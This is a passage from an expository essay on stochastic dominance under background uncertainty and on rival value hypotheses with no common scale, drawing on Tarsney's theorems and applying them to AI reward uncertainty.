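# Stochastic dominance across rival value hypotheses that share no common scale

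## Value hypotheses, scales and stochastic dominance

When the results of options are uncertain, one option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level and more likely to reach at least one. Almost no decision theorists think it rational to pick a dominated option, and people with very different attitudes to risk can agree on this. But in most pairs of options, neither dominates the other. For those, the usual advice is to pick the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

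Both ideas are easiest to apply when value is measured on a single scale, such as money or lives saved. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown that on such a scale, uncertainty about how much value the world already contains can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. It is much less clear what happens when an agent takes several rival accounts of value seriously and nothing determines how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on another.

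A value hypothesis is an account of what is valuable that the agent gives some credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A payoff is how good the overall result of an option is according to a value hypothesis. Humans hold several value hypotheses at once, and there are two reasons to expect the same of an AI.

### Ambiguous signals and moral disagreement

Developers rarely write down what an AI should value. More often, they use human choices or demonstrations to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

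*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a small example of this. A person compares single steps of behaviour and always picks the step with the higher reward. Two reward functions then produce the same answers but have different best actions from the same starting state. Error-free answers of this kind, however many there are, show which of two rewards is larger but not in what proportion, and the proportions matter when an action's results depend on chance.

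So it makes sense to treat the true reward function as unknown, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as a random variable for this reason. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study assistance games, in which a human and a robot share one utility function but only the human knows it, and the robot has to learn it from the human's choices. They prove that if the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about that function. They also point out that annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot reply that the two are incomparable. An annotator who finds them incomparable may choose differently on different days, which will look irrational to the learner, so some apparent noise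 in preference data may reflect incomparability.

The other reason is moral disagreement. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that nobody should be nearly certain of a contested moral view, because ethics is hard, equally careful people disagree about it, and people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. A developer who accepts this has little justification for building one moral theory into a machine. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a common alternative, in which researchers elicit people's ethical preferences in simulated scenarios, infer the reward functions that would explain those preferences, and aggregate them into the AI's reward function.

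In that pipeline, the credence of an ethical theory represents the share of people who endorse it, not the probability that the theory is correct. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) explain why the difference matters in *Loudness*, a technical note on AI systems that are unsure of their own goals. An agent unsure of the right preferences can gather more information, but in a society with conflicting interests there may be no fact about who is right. The arithmetic of a single choice is the same on either reading, however, and that arithmetic has the same problem in both cases.

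### Why expected value needs an exchange rate

The obvious way to handle uncertainty about value is to treat it like any other uncertainty. You multiply an option's payoff on each hypothesis by your credence in that hypothesis, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

The plan has a problem because the hypotheses' utilities share no common scale. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*. But the preferences don't determine the zero or unit of *u*, so for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, the function *a·u* + *b* represents the same preferences. Rescaling doesn't affect the choices of an agent with one utility function,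 but it can change the choices of an agent weighing two. Suppose an AI is unsure whether it should maximise paperclips or staples. Doubling every number on the paperclip side leaves that hypothesis's ranking of gambles unchanged but doubles its weight in the AI's decisions.

Fallenstein and Stiennon isolate the problem with a bit of algebra. Write the utility of option *x* on hypothesis *i* as

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *m*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ(*x*),

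where *m*ᵢ is the lowest value the function takes, *s*ᵢ is the distance from lowest to highest, and *n*ᵢ is the same function squeezed to run from 0 to 1. With credences *p*ᵢ, the expected value of *x* is

Σ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ(*x*).

The left-hand sum is the same for every option, so it does not affect the choice. In the remaining terms, credence and range occur only as the product *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Fallenstein and Stiennon rescale these products to add up to 1 and call each result the "loudness" of its hypothesis. A hypothesis with credence 0.1 and a range of 90 is as loud as one with credence 0.9 and a range of 10. If nothing supports the range, the loudness is arbitrary, even if the credence rests on evidence. They think the problem is worst when the hypotheses concern another agent's preferences. The utility function is then only a way to describe that agent's behaviour, and there is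 no clear sense in which the agent's preferences are "twice as strong" on one hypothesis as on another.

The AI lacks an exchange rate, the number *k* of units on hypothesis A that one unit on hypothesis B is worth. Better learning does not obviously supply it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under favourable assumptions, a learned reward function differs from the original only by "some constant factor". That is a good result for an agent with one reward function, but an agent with two cannot convert between their units without knowing how the constant factors compare.

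Sometimes the hypotheses themselves determine the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. It is natural to suppose that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both hypotheses, which settles *k*. Most pairs of hypotheses are harder to compare. Suppose an agent can save five people by killing one, and divides its credence between classical utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. The expected value of each option depends on whether breaking the ban is worse under the absolutist view than four extra deaths are under utilitarianism. It is hard to see what could make either answer true, given that at least one of the two views is false.

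A bad exchange rate between hypotheses can do serious damage. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right-hand room will die without help. The left-hand room is equally likely to contain four residents or nobody. The robot is almost sure of a utilitarian hypothesis, which favours the left room, but has a very small credence in a deontological one (a morality of duties), which requires it to help the person in plain danger.

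| | Utilitarian payoff (credence 0.99) | Deontological payoff (credence 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it gives 99% credence to a hypothesis that opposes this choice. This is an example of swamping, in which a hypothesis with very large claimed stakes decides the choice despite low credence. Philosophers usually call it fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, regards it as inherited from ordinary expected value theory, in which tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can already dominate a decision.

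Szabo and colleagues assume that all four payoffs are on one numerical scale, so they attribute the problem to the credence-weighted average and propose replacing it with a weighted median or a trimmed mean. Without that assumption the diagnosis changes, because the robot's choice depends on how the columns are scaled. Dividing the deontological column by 1,000 preserves the ranking of the rooms and the proportions within the column, but the expected values become −1.09 and −1.99 and the robot goes left. Any divisor above about 91 has this effect. Szabo and colleagues would object that the large numbers represent the force of an obligation and can't simply be normalised away. That may be right, but then the force of the obligation relative to a life saved is an exchange rate that someone has to defend. Normalisation rules, which fix the rate from the structure of the hypotheses, are one attempt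 to do that.

### What "no common scale" can mean

Some value hypotheses contain more information than others. On an interval scale, which the utility functions above use, ratios of differences are meaningful, so the step from *x* to *y* can be three times the step from *y* to *z*. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers preserves it, so 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to 1, 2, 1,000. An ordinal hypothesis ranks outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another. Much of everyday morality looks ordinal, since people readily agree that one wrong is worse than another but seldom that it is ten times worse.

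Comparisons *between* hypotheses are separate and come in two kinds. Under unit comparability, we can compare differences in value across hypotheses. For example, the gain from *x* to *y* on A might be twice the gain from *w* to *z* on B. Under level comparability, we can say whether the payoff of *x* on A is better than, worse than or equal to the payoff of *y* on B.

It is possible to have one without the other. If two climbers on different mountains each know how many metres they have climbed since base camp, but nobody knows the altitude of either camp, they can work out who has climbed further but not who is higher. If they instead have no instruments but can see each other across a valley, they can tell who is higher, but not by how much or who has climbed further.

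The complaint that two hypotheses share no common scale could mean that they have comparable levels but no common unit, comparable units but no common levels, or neither. MacAskill and colleagues use "incomparable" for the last case. Their book covers comparable units and full incomparability. It does not cover ordinal hypotheses with comparable levels, for which Tarsney and Ron Aboodi have proposed stochastic dominance as a test.

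More optimistically, a common scale may exist but be hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) raises this possibility because people do seem to manage trade-offs between moral outlooks. Researchers could ask human experts what to do in a range of morally uncertain cases and infer the scale from their answers. If the scale exists, an AI would be uncertain about the value of *k*, which is a much easier problem than *k* not existing. Still, even if experts trade two theories off at a steady rate, that doesn't show the rate is right.

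### The coin tickets

An example from Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) shows why stochastic dominance has such a good reputation. Someone is about to flip a fair coin and offers a choice of two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

| Chance of winning at least | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
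| Heads ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket does at least as well in every column and better in the last, so it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket. It does not *statewise* dominate, because that requires a payoff at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, and the Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads.

The standard argument that the buyer should not care about this starts by rearranging the Tails ticket so that it pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails. Because the coin is fair, the rearranged ticket offers the same payoffs with the same probabilities as the original. But it statewise dominates the Heads ticket, since it pays $2 rather than $1 on heads and both pay nothing on tails. Anyone who rejects statewise dominated options, and who thinks an option's merit depends only on its payoffs and their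 probabilities, must therefore prefer the original Tails ticket to the Heads ticket. If the states are not equally likely, one can divide them into smaller states that are equally likely and rearrange the payoffs among those.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that it doesn't matter which state a payoff occurs in. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend this assumption on the grounds that a buyer who cares about money should care about the chances of getting it, not about whether those chances line up with heads or tails. They acknowledge that some philosophers resist the conclusion when an agent has no preference between certain outcomes, but argue that dominance holds even then. The assumption is very hard to deny, at least when the payoffs are money.

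Now suppose the two states differ in which value hypothesis is correct, so "heads" becomes "A is correct" and "tails" becomes "B is correct". One option has value 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is correct, and the other has value 0 if A is correct and 2 if B is correct. The earlier argument works only if we can move the value of 2 from the state where B is correct to the state where A is correct, and it is better there than a value of 1. A dollar on heads is the same as a dollar on tails, but whether 2 on B is better than 1 on A is a question about how levels of value compare across the hypotheses, and it may have no answer.

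Statewise dominance does not require a common scale, because it compares payoffs only within each hypothesis. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare has moral value and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order the risotto.

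### Act or Wait

Most choices are harder than Jane's. Suppose an AI must choose between Act and Wait, and gives credence one half to each of hypotheses A and B. Act is better than Wait by 3 units on A and worse by 1 unit on B, where each hypothesis has its own unit.

Statewise dominance is no help, because Act is better on A and worse on B. Nor is it any use telling the AI to follow its favourite hypothesis, or the option most likely to be right, since the credences are equal. With an exchange rate, expected value does give an answer. In the units of A, the expected advantage of Act is

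½ · 3 − ½ · *k* = (3 − *k*)/2.

Act is ahead by 1 unit if *k* is 1 and behind by 1 unit if *k* is 5. The formula does not depend on how good things are on A or B to begin with. If every payoff on B rises by a million, both options gain the same half million in expectation.

Dominance depends on what the formula leaves out. Let *k* be 1 and the payoff of Wait on A be 0, and vary the payoff of Wait on B.

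| Wait (on A, on B) | Act (on A, on B) | Expected advantage of Act | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 1 | neither option |
| 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 1 | Act dominates |
| 0, 10 | 3, 9 | 1 | neither option |

In the middle row, Act is certain to yield at least 1, while Wait has an even chance of doing so. The two options are equally likely to reach 2, and only Act can reach 3. Act dominates whenever the payoff of Wait on B lies between 1 and 3, and outside that range neither option dominates. The rows differ only in their levels, with the same gains, losses, credences and exchange rate in each.

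So expected value needs comparable units but not comparable levels, whereas dominance over all hypotheses together needs comparable levels but not comparable units. In the middle row, dominance depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which from lowest to highest are Wait on A, Act on B, Wait on B and Act on A. As long as that order holds, Act dominates whatever the sizes of the gaps between them, even if its expected value no longer exists. Tarsney's background result is about dominance, so extending it to A and B together requires settling how their levels compare, which a value for *k* alone does not do.

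## One value scale: how background uncertainty creates dominance

With a single value hypothesis, every payoff falls in one ranking, so there is no need to compare levels across hypotheses. Tarsney (2020) works in this setting in *Exceeding Expectations*. He wants a rule for risky choices that requires the option with the higher expected value in ordinary cases, but leaves people free to decline it when its advantage comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it.

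This rule becomes much stricter once you count the value that exists whatever you do. If you leave that value out, the rule seems far too permissive. It lets you prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving a thousand, because the first option is slightly more likely to save anyone.

Tarsney splits the overall payoff of an option into two parts. The simple payoff is what the option itself yields, and the background payoff is everything else. For example, an investor choosing a retirement fund cares about her total wealth at 65, which is the value of her shares in the fund plus that of her other assets. The background payoff is uncertain, and it is independent of which option the agent picks and how that option turns out.

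### The Basic Gamble

Tarsney's main example is a gamble that saves two lives with probability one half and otherwise causes one death. All the lives have equal value and nothing else matters. The alternative is to do nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, at ½ · 2 − ½ · 1 = ½ of a life, but it does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to yield at least 0 and the gamble does so only half the time.

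Suppose we now add a background whose value follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. The peak is at 0, and the scale parameter, which measures the distribution's spread, is 10.

| Chance of an overall payoff of at least | −20 | 0 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.932 | 0.500 | 0.068 |
| Basic Gamble | 0.935 | 0.522 | 0.072 |

The gamble is ahead at all three levels, and in fact at every level, so it dominates.

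For any level *x*, the gamble helps you reach *x* if you win and the background falls short of *x* by no more than 2. It stops you from reaching *x* if you lose and the background is above *x* by less than 1. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble improves your chance of reaching *x* whenever the background is more likely to lie in the two units below *x* than in the one unit above it.

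Above the peak this is always true, because the stretch below *x* is both wider and more probable per unit. Below the peak the density rises as you move up, which favours the unit above *x*. But the stretch below is twice as wide, so it is still more probable as long as the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3. A Laplace background with a scale of at least 4.33 meets this condition, though an exact calculation shows that any scale above about 2.08 is enough. At that scale the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the distribution, is about 2.9 lives, roughly the distance between the gamble's two results. The background therefore doesn't have to be vast.

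A normal distribution does not work, however wide it is. Far enough down its lower tail, the density rises so steeply that the one unit above *x* holds more probability than the two units below it, so doing nothing is safer at those levels. A background with a fixed minimum also fails, because only the gamble can leave the world one life below that minimum. Tarsney therefore assumes large tails, which shrink no faster than exponentially. Formally, if *β* is the density of the background, he requires its proportional rate of change, |*β*′(*x*)|/*β*(*x*), to have a finite upper bound.

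### The Sufficiency Theorem

The same reasoning applies to any pair of options *O* and *P*. Let Δ(*x*) be the chance that *O* yields a simple payoff of at least *x*, minus the chance that *P* does. The upside *U* is the total area between Δ and zero where Δ is positive, and the downside *D* is the total area where Δ is negative. The expected value of *O* minus that of *P* is *U* − *D*. For the Basic Gamble against doing nothing, Δ is −½ over the one unit from −1 to 0 and +½ over the two units from 0 to 2, so *U* is 1 and *D* is ½.

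Let *r* be the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points that are no further apart than the range over which Δ differs from zero. In the example that range is 3. Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem is then:

if *U*/*D* > *r*, then *O* stochastically dominates *P*.

The proof is short. At any overall level *v*, the advantage of *O* is

∫ *β*(*y*) Δ(*v* − *y*) d*y*,

which is an average of Δ weighted by the background density. Over the relevant stretch these weights differ by a factor of *r* at most. So the worst that can happen to *O* is that all of its downside gets *r* times as much weight as its upside. If the upside is more than *r* times as large to begin with, *O* stays ahead, and this holds at every *v*.

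Stretching the background brings *r* closer to 1. If the background density's proportional rate of change never exceeds *d*, the density changes by a factor of at most *e*^(*dR*) over a range *R*. Stretching the distribution by a factor *s* replaces *d* with *d*/*s*. So whenever *O* has the higher expected value, a sufficiently stretched background makes *O* dominant. If a Laplace background has an interquartile range ten times *R*, *r* is about 1.15, and an upside 15% larger than the downside is always enough for dominance.

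This constrains even people who don't aim to maximise expected value. Someone with a very cautious utility function still rejects dominated options, and nearly all decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes also rule them out. If the background uncertainty is wide enough, people of both kinds must rank ordinary gambles almost exactly by expected value.

Philosophers have more often argued for this conclusion by appealing to the long run. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that over a long series of decisions, all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would prefer to choose the option with the higher expected value every time, and that this preference should guide each choice in the series. Tarsney's argument doesn't depend on that link between a single choice and a series, and it applies even to extraordinarily risk-averse agents, but it does require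 background uncertainty.

### The result of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the same phenomenon independently of Tarsney. Their paper, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), proves that if gambles *X* and *Y* have finite expectations and *X* has the higher one, then some random variable *Z*, independent of both, makes *X* + *Z* stochastically dominate *Y* + *Z*.

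Pomatto and colleagues' proof also starts from the fact that the upside is larger than the downside. Spreading *Z* very thinly puts *X* ahead over a wide middle region, but keeping it ahead in the tails is the hard part. They do this by building *Z* to suit the two gambles. Most of the time *Z* is an ordinary normal variable, but with a small probability it includes one or more extra random terms, which thicken the tails. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 at even odds, they find a *Z* that is normal with probability 99% and has an overall standard deviation of $3,525. They compare this to the risk people already carry from unemployment or changes in house prices.

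They also show that further independent noise never undoes dominance, so if one source of background uncertainty is enough to create it, a second independent source won't cancel it. They prove that if *Y* has a better best case than *X*, *Z* must have thick tails to create dominance, so a normal distribution won't work.

Pomatto and colleagues allow the gambles any distribution with a finite mean, whereas Tarsney assumes that each option has finitely many simple payoffs. But their theorem only shows that a suitable background exists for each pair or finite list of gambles. Tarsney takes the shape of the background as given and works out which choices it settles. This is closer to an agent's actual situation, since nobody chooses how uncertain to be about the universe. The theorem of Pomatto and colleagues also implies that *every* long shot with the higher expected value is dominant given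 some background, so an agent can be free to refuse one only because of limits on the background they actually have.

*Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the existence result to weaker forms of dominance, which can rank gambles with equal means by their variances and higher moments. Tarsney's argument uses only ordinary first-order dominance.

### Why some long shots stay optional

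A probability *p* of winning a prize cannot raise your chance of reaching any payoff level by more than *p*, however large the prize is. Tarsney's Necessity Theorem generalises this. Write Δ⁻ for the size of Δ where it is negative, and zero elsewhere. Then *O* dominates *P* only if

max Δ(*x*) > max ∫ Δ⁻(*v* − *y*) *β*(*y*) d*y*,

where the maximum on the right is over all overall levels *v*. The right-hand side is the most that choosing *O* takes away from the chance of reaching any level. What *O* adds at a given level is an average of the positive values of Δ, so it can never be more than the largest of them. If even the largest is too small to cover the loss at some level, *O* is behind there and doesn't dominate.

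If you multiply a prize by 1,000 and divide the chance of winning it by 1,000, the expected value stays the same, but the left-hand side of the inequality shrinks while the loss on the right hardly changes. If you repeat this enough times, dominance must fail.

Tarsney illustrates this with a Laplace background that has 95% of its probability between −500 and 500 lives, which gives a scale parameter of about 166.9. In both of his gambles, you lose one life with probability 0.5, win with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens. He also reports results for a Cauchy background with the same 95% interval but much heavier tails.

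| Prize | Higher expected value if *p* exceeds | Dominates doing nothing if *p* exceeds (Laplace) | Dominates doing nothing if *p* exceeds (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 | 0.009452 |

The two tests give almost the same result for the small prize. For the large prize, with the Laplace background, stochastic dominance requires a chance of winning about twelve times as high as expected value does.

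The 0.0030 comes from the lower tail. At a level *x* well below the peak, the probability that the background lies in the one unit just above *x* is about 0.6% of the probability that it lies below *x*. Losing a life half the time therefore raises the probability below *x* by 0.3% of its original value. Winning 2,000 lives moves nearly all of the probability below *x* to above it, but this happens only with probability *p*, so *p* has to exceed 0.3%. A prize of two million lives would not help, because 2,000 lives is already enough to move nearly all of it.

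Tarsney defines the long shot only for values of *p* up to 0.0005, so no gamble in that range dominates doing nothing. At *p* = 0.0005, the long shot is the Basic Gamble with 1,000 times the prize and 1/1,000 the chance of winning. Both have an expected value of half a life, but only the Basic Gamble dominates doing nothing.

Despite its heavier tails, the Cauchy background makes dominance harder to achieve than the Laplace background does, because fixing the 95% interval leaves the Cauchy distribution much narrower in the middle. Its interquartile range is about 79 lives, compared with 231 for the Laplace. Once the tails are heavy enough, dispersion matters more than exactly how heavy they are.

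### A rule of thumb for the threshold

Many real choices are between a safe option and a long shot. Suppose you can save *s* lives for certain, or take a probability *p* of saving an astronomical number. If the long shot fails, you are *s* lives worse off than you would have been. This costs you level *x* whenever the background falls short of *x* by *s* or less, and near the peak the chance of that is roughly *s* divided by the interquartile range of the background. The long shot can't make up for the loss unless *p* is about as large, which gives the approximate threshold

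*p* ≈ *s* / IQR.

For a Laplace background and an enormous prize, the exact threshold is about 1.4 times this ratio. If the safe option saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the long shot dominates only if *p* is at least about one in a hundred million.

The size of the prize does not appear in the formula. Once the prize is far larger than the interquartile range, making it even larger, or infinite, hardly affects the threshold. An agent who maximises expected value would give up any finite amount for a 1% chance of an infinite reward. But with a Laplace background with a scale of 1,000, dominance requires her to give up only about 10 units for that chance.

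The same feature protects against Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If you are sceptical, he promises more. To resist him, someone who maximises expected value must lower her credence that he will deliver at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Someone who follows Tarsney's rule only needs her credence to fall below the threshold set by the value of the wallet and the dispersion of the background. Below it, the rule never requires her to hand over the wallet, however much he promises, though it still permits her to.

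### How uncertain is the background?

All of this requires background uncertainty with large tails and wide dispersion. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world should have such uncertainty.

With thinner tails, you would have to think the universe is far more likely to contain about minus nineteen trillion units of value than one unit less. Your confidence in such comparisons would have to grow without limit as the numbers got more extreme, yet nobody has evidence to distinguish such similar hypotheses.

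A more concrete argument starts from the fact that astronomers know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. For a finite universe, one physically motivated prior treats all degrees of curvature within a range as equally likely. The probability density of a volume *V* is then proportional to *V*^(−5/3), which falls far more slowly than any exponential. If larger universes don't have a much lower density of beings with good or bad lives, and the average life might be either good or bad, then total welfare has heavy tails in both directions.

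Tarsney also points out that an agent unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates. Even a little credence in a heavy-tailed distribution then gives the average heavy tails, because the heaviest-tailed candidate largely determines the average far enough out. His point is correct but of limited help, because the Sufficiency Theorem depends on how steeply the density drops at its steepest, and it could still drop steeply before the heavy tails take over.

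The cosmological argument supports tails heavy enough to cause problems for expected value theory. With a density proportional to *V*^(−5/3), the expected volume of the universe is infinite, and if average welfare could be either positive or negative, the expected total value of the world is undefined whatever anyone does. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution like this for the value of humanity's future. If it does, expected value theory applied to total value never ranks one real option above another. Stochastic dominance is less vulnerable to this problem, since the Sufficiency Theorem uses only the expectations of the simple payoffs. However, humanity's future depends partly on our choices, so some of the heavy tails Wilkinson describes may belong to the simple payoffs, and Tarsney's theorems don't cover that case.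 They also don't cover an infinite universe, which Tarsney sets aside because philosophers have no agreed way to compare infinite worlds.

Wide dispersion is easier to defend. About 10¹¹ humans and more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived so far, and nobody knows whether their lives were good on average. Life on other planets and other people's future choices add to the uncertainty. If people make *n* similar and independent choices, the spread of the combined results grows with the square root of *n*. Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range must be at least on the order of 10⁹ lives and may be far larger.

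Tarsney considers people who care about total value but also give weight to keeping promises, being a good friend or pursuing their own projects, and assumes that these considerations add to total value. Their background uncertainty is as wide as a utilitarian's. A broken promise would have to be as bad as hundreds of millions of deaths to be comparable with the dispersion of that background, and only extreme views treat ordinary duties that way. But these people's theory already contains an exchange rate between promises and lives, while an agent torn between two separate theories may have no exchange rate between them.

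Tarsney also considers people whose concern is "parochial" and stops at their village, their family or themselves. Their background uncertainty is much narrower, but the stakes of most of their decisions are smaller too. Your uncertainty about how well your whole life will go is large compared with what depends on a typical choice. It is less certain that the background has large tails, because that requires a nonzero probability of a single village's welfare exceeding any given limit. Tarsney is inclined to accept this because he thinks only *a priori* impossibilities, and perhaps claims that observation directly contradicts, deserve a probability of zero. He admits that this view is controversial and does not defend it. If there is a worst possible fate for a village, a gamble that might make things worse cannot strictly dominate doing nothing, although it may come very close.

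### Should distant value matter?

It seems bizarre that whether you must take a risk with someone's life could depend on how unsure you are about beings in other galaxies, whom you can never affect. Tarsney replies with a story in which Methuselah, the only sentient being that will ever exist, has one choice to make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation. But Methuselah has no long run and his universe contains nothing else of value, and Tarsney thinks he may reasonably choose either.

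Methuselah now also has a box. After he chooses, it will draw a number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000, and he will receive that many extra years of happy life, or of unhappy life if the number is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel out, so he lives only the balance. The safe option was attractive because it guaranteed at least 100 happy years. With the box, it gives him only a 50% chance of that, while the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. Tarsney concludes, convincingly, that Methuselah should now take the gamble.

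The next step replaces the number in the box with the welfare of distant beings. Alice is a utilitarian who faces the same choice on behalf of other people, and her uncertainty about the rest of the world's welfare has the same distribution as the number in the box. A utilitarian doesn't care whose welfare is at stake, so if Methuselah should gamble, so should Alice. Tarsney extends the argument to Bob, who has a more ordinary, pluralistic morality but the same distribution of overall payoffs. For any level of overall value, the gamble gives Bob a better chance of reaching at least that level.

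Tarsney's argument is convincing for anyone who wants the world as a whole to go better, but less so for someone who mainly wants to *make* a difference. If Alice wants to be confident that she herself has done some good, she cares about the simple payoff, and the value in distant galaxies doesn't matter to her. The argument assumes that total value counts, so it gives her no reason to change her aim.

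Some people who do care about the total also face a puzzle. Suppose Methuselah's caution about a given gamble doesn't depend on how many years he already has. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion and represent it with the utility function −*e*^(−*tx*), where a larger *t* means more caution. If *t* is 0.001 and Methuselah knew the box's number in advance, he would take the certain 100 years whatever the number was. When he doesn't know it, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, because the tails of the background are too thick. Pomatto and colleagues note that thick tails rule out utility functions of this family. So his utility function can't rank the options, and by dominance he should take the gamble, even though he knows he would prefer the safe option after looking in the box.

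Nobody whose expected utilities are finite can be in this position. Someone who preferred the safe option for every possible number would also prefer it on average, and dominance rules that out. So the puzzle arises only for an unusual kind of caution. While the box is closed, the gamble is more likely than the safe option to deliver any total Methuselah might want. That seems the stronger consideration, but acting on it means going against a preference he is certain to have once he learns the number.

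### The long shots that remain compulsory

Tarsney's rule may still require you to take some long shots. Suppose you can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion, and so perhaps make 10⁵² future lives possible. The rule of thumb puts the threshold at one in a billion when the interquartile range is 10¹¹ lives. If the range is significantly larger than that, the long shot is probably compulsory. Tarsney finds a range of this size plausible, though not indisputable. With his more cautious figure of 10⁹, you would be free to save the 100 people.

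More extreme long shots are easier to refuse. If you could lower the probability of catastrophe by only 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain would still be 10²² lives, but the long shot would dominate only if the interquartile range were around 10³² lives or more.

People who like the rule because it seems to allow caution may therefore be disappointed. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* emphasises that under extreme uncertainty about the universe, the supposed gamble is better "across the board" than the supposed guarantee. Tarsney says the most serious intuitive worry about the rule is that it demands too much, since it may require taking gambles with odds of one in a billion or worse. He doesn't regard this as an objection, because he thinks the case for rejecting dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. If a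 strange-looking gamble turns out to be dominant, he thinks we have discovered a good reason to take it.

That reply is fair if we are confident about the background. But the threshold is inversely proportional to the interquartile range, and estimates of that range could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Learning something new about cosmology could therefore mean that someone is no longer permitted to decline a long shot.

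*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) makes the opposite complaint, that the rule demands too little. The essay calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, because two options have no ranking when neither dominates. It would keep expected value and use dominance as a backup when expected value fails. This criticism is strongest when the background uncertainty is narrow, because Tarsney's rule then permits choosing a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand. With a wide background, such cases largely disappear. The essay's alternative would also require taking every long shot with the higher finite expected value, a requirement Tarsney wanted to avoid.

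Tarsney (2025) lists a later paper on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

### What the result assumes

Apart from large tails and a wide dispersion, the result depends on three assumptions about payoffs.

- There is one ordering of overall payoffs. Tarsney also applies dominance to ordinal and incomparable payoffs, but his two theorems do not cover them.

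- Simple and background payoffs add up. The agent doesn't need the numbers in advance. If her ranking of overall payoffs meets certain conditions, then suitable numbers exist and are unique apart from the choice of zero points and a unit. The main condition is that whether one simple payoff is better than another never depends on the background. A theory that values average welfare violates it, because adding a moderately happy person is an improvement only if that person's welfare is above the existing average.

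- The background is independent of the simple payoff. This fails more often than one might expect. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that insect welfare matters and that it doesn't, and can protect a habitat at a gain of 3 if it matters and a loss of 1 if it doesn't. If insect welfare matters, the world also contains an enormous extra amount of value or disvalue. The gain may then fall at payoff levels far away from those where the loss falls, and so do nothing to offset it there. An agent with several value hypotheses has this problem in general, because the correct hypothesis determines both what her options are worth and how much value the world already contains.

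## Two hypotheses joined by an assumed exchange rate

Suppose the AI uses an assumed exchange rate between the two hypotheses, either because its developers picked a number or because it adopted one for want of anything better. Every payoff then sits on one scale. But a common scale alone doesn't guarantee that Tarsney's theorems apply, so enough background uncertainty may not always make the option with the higher expected value dominant.

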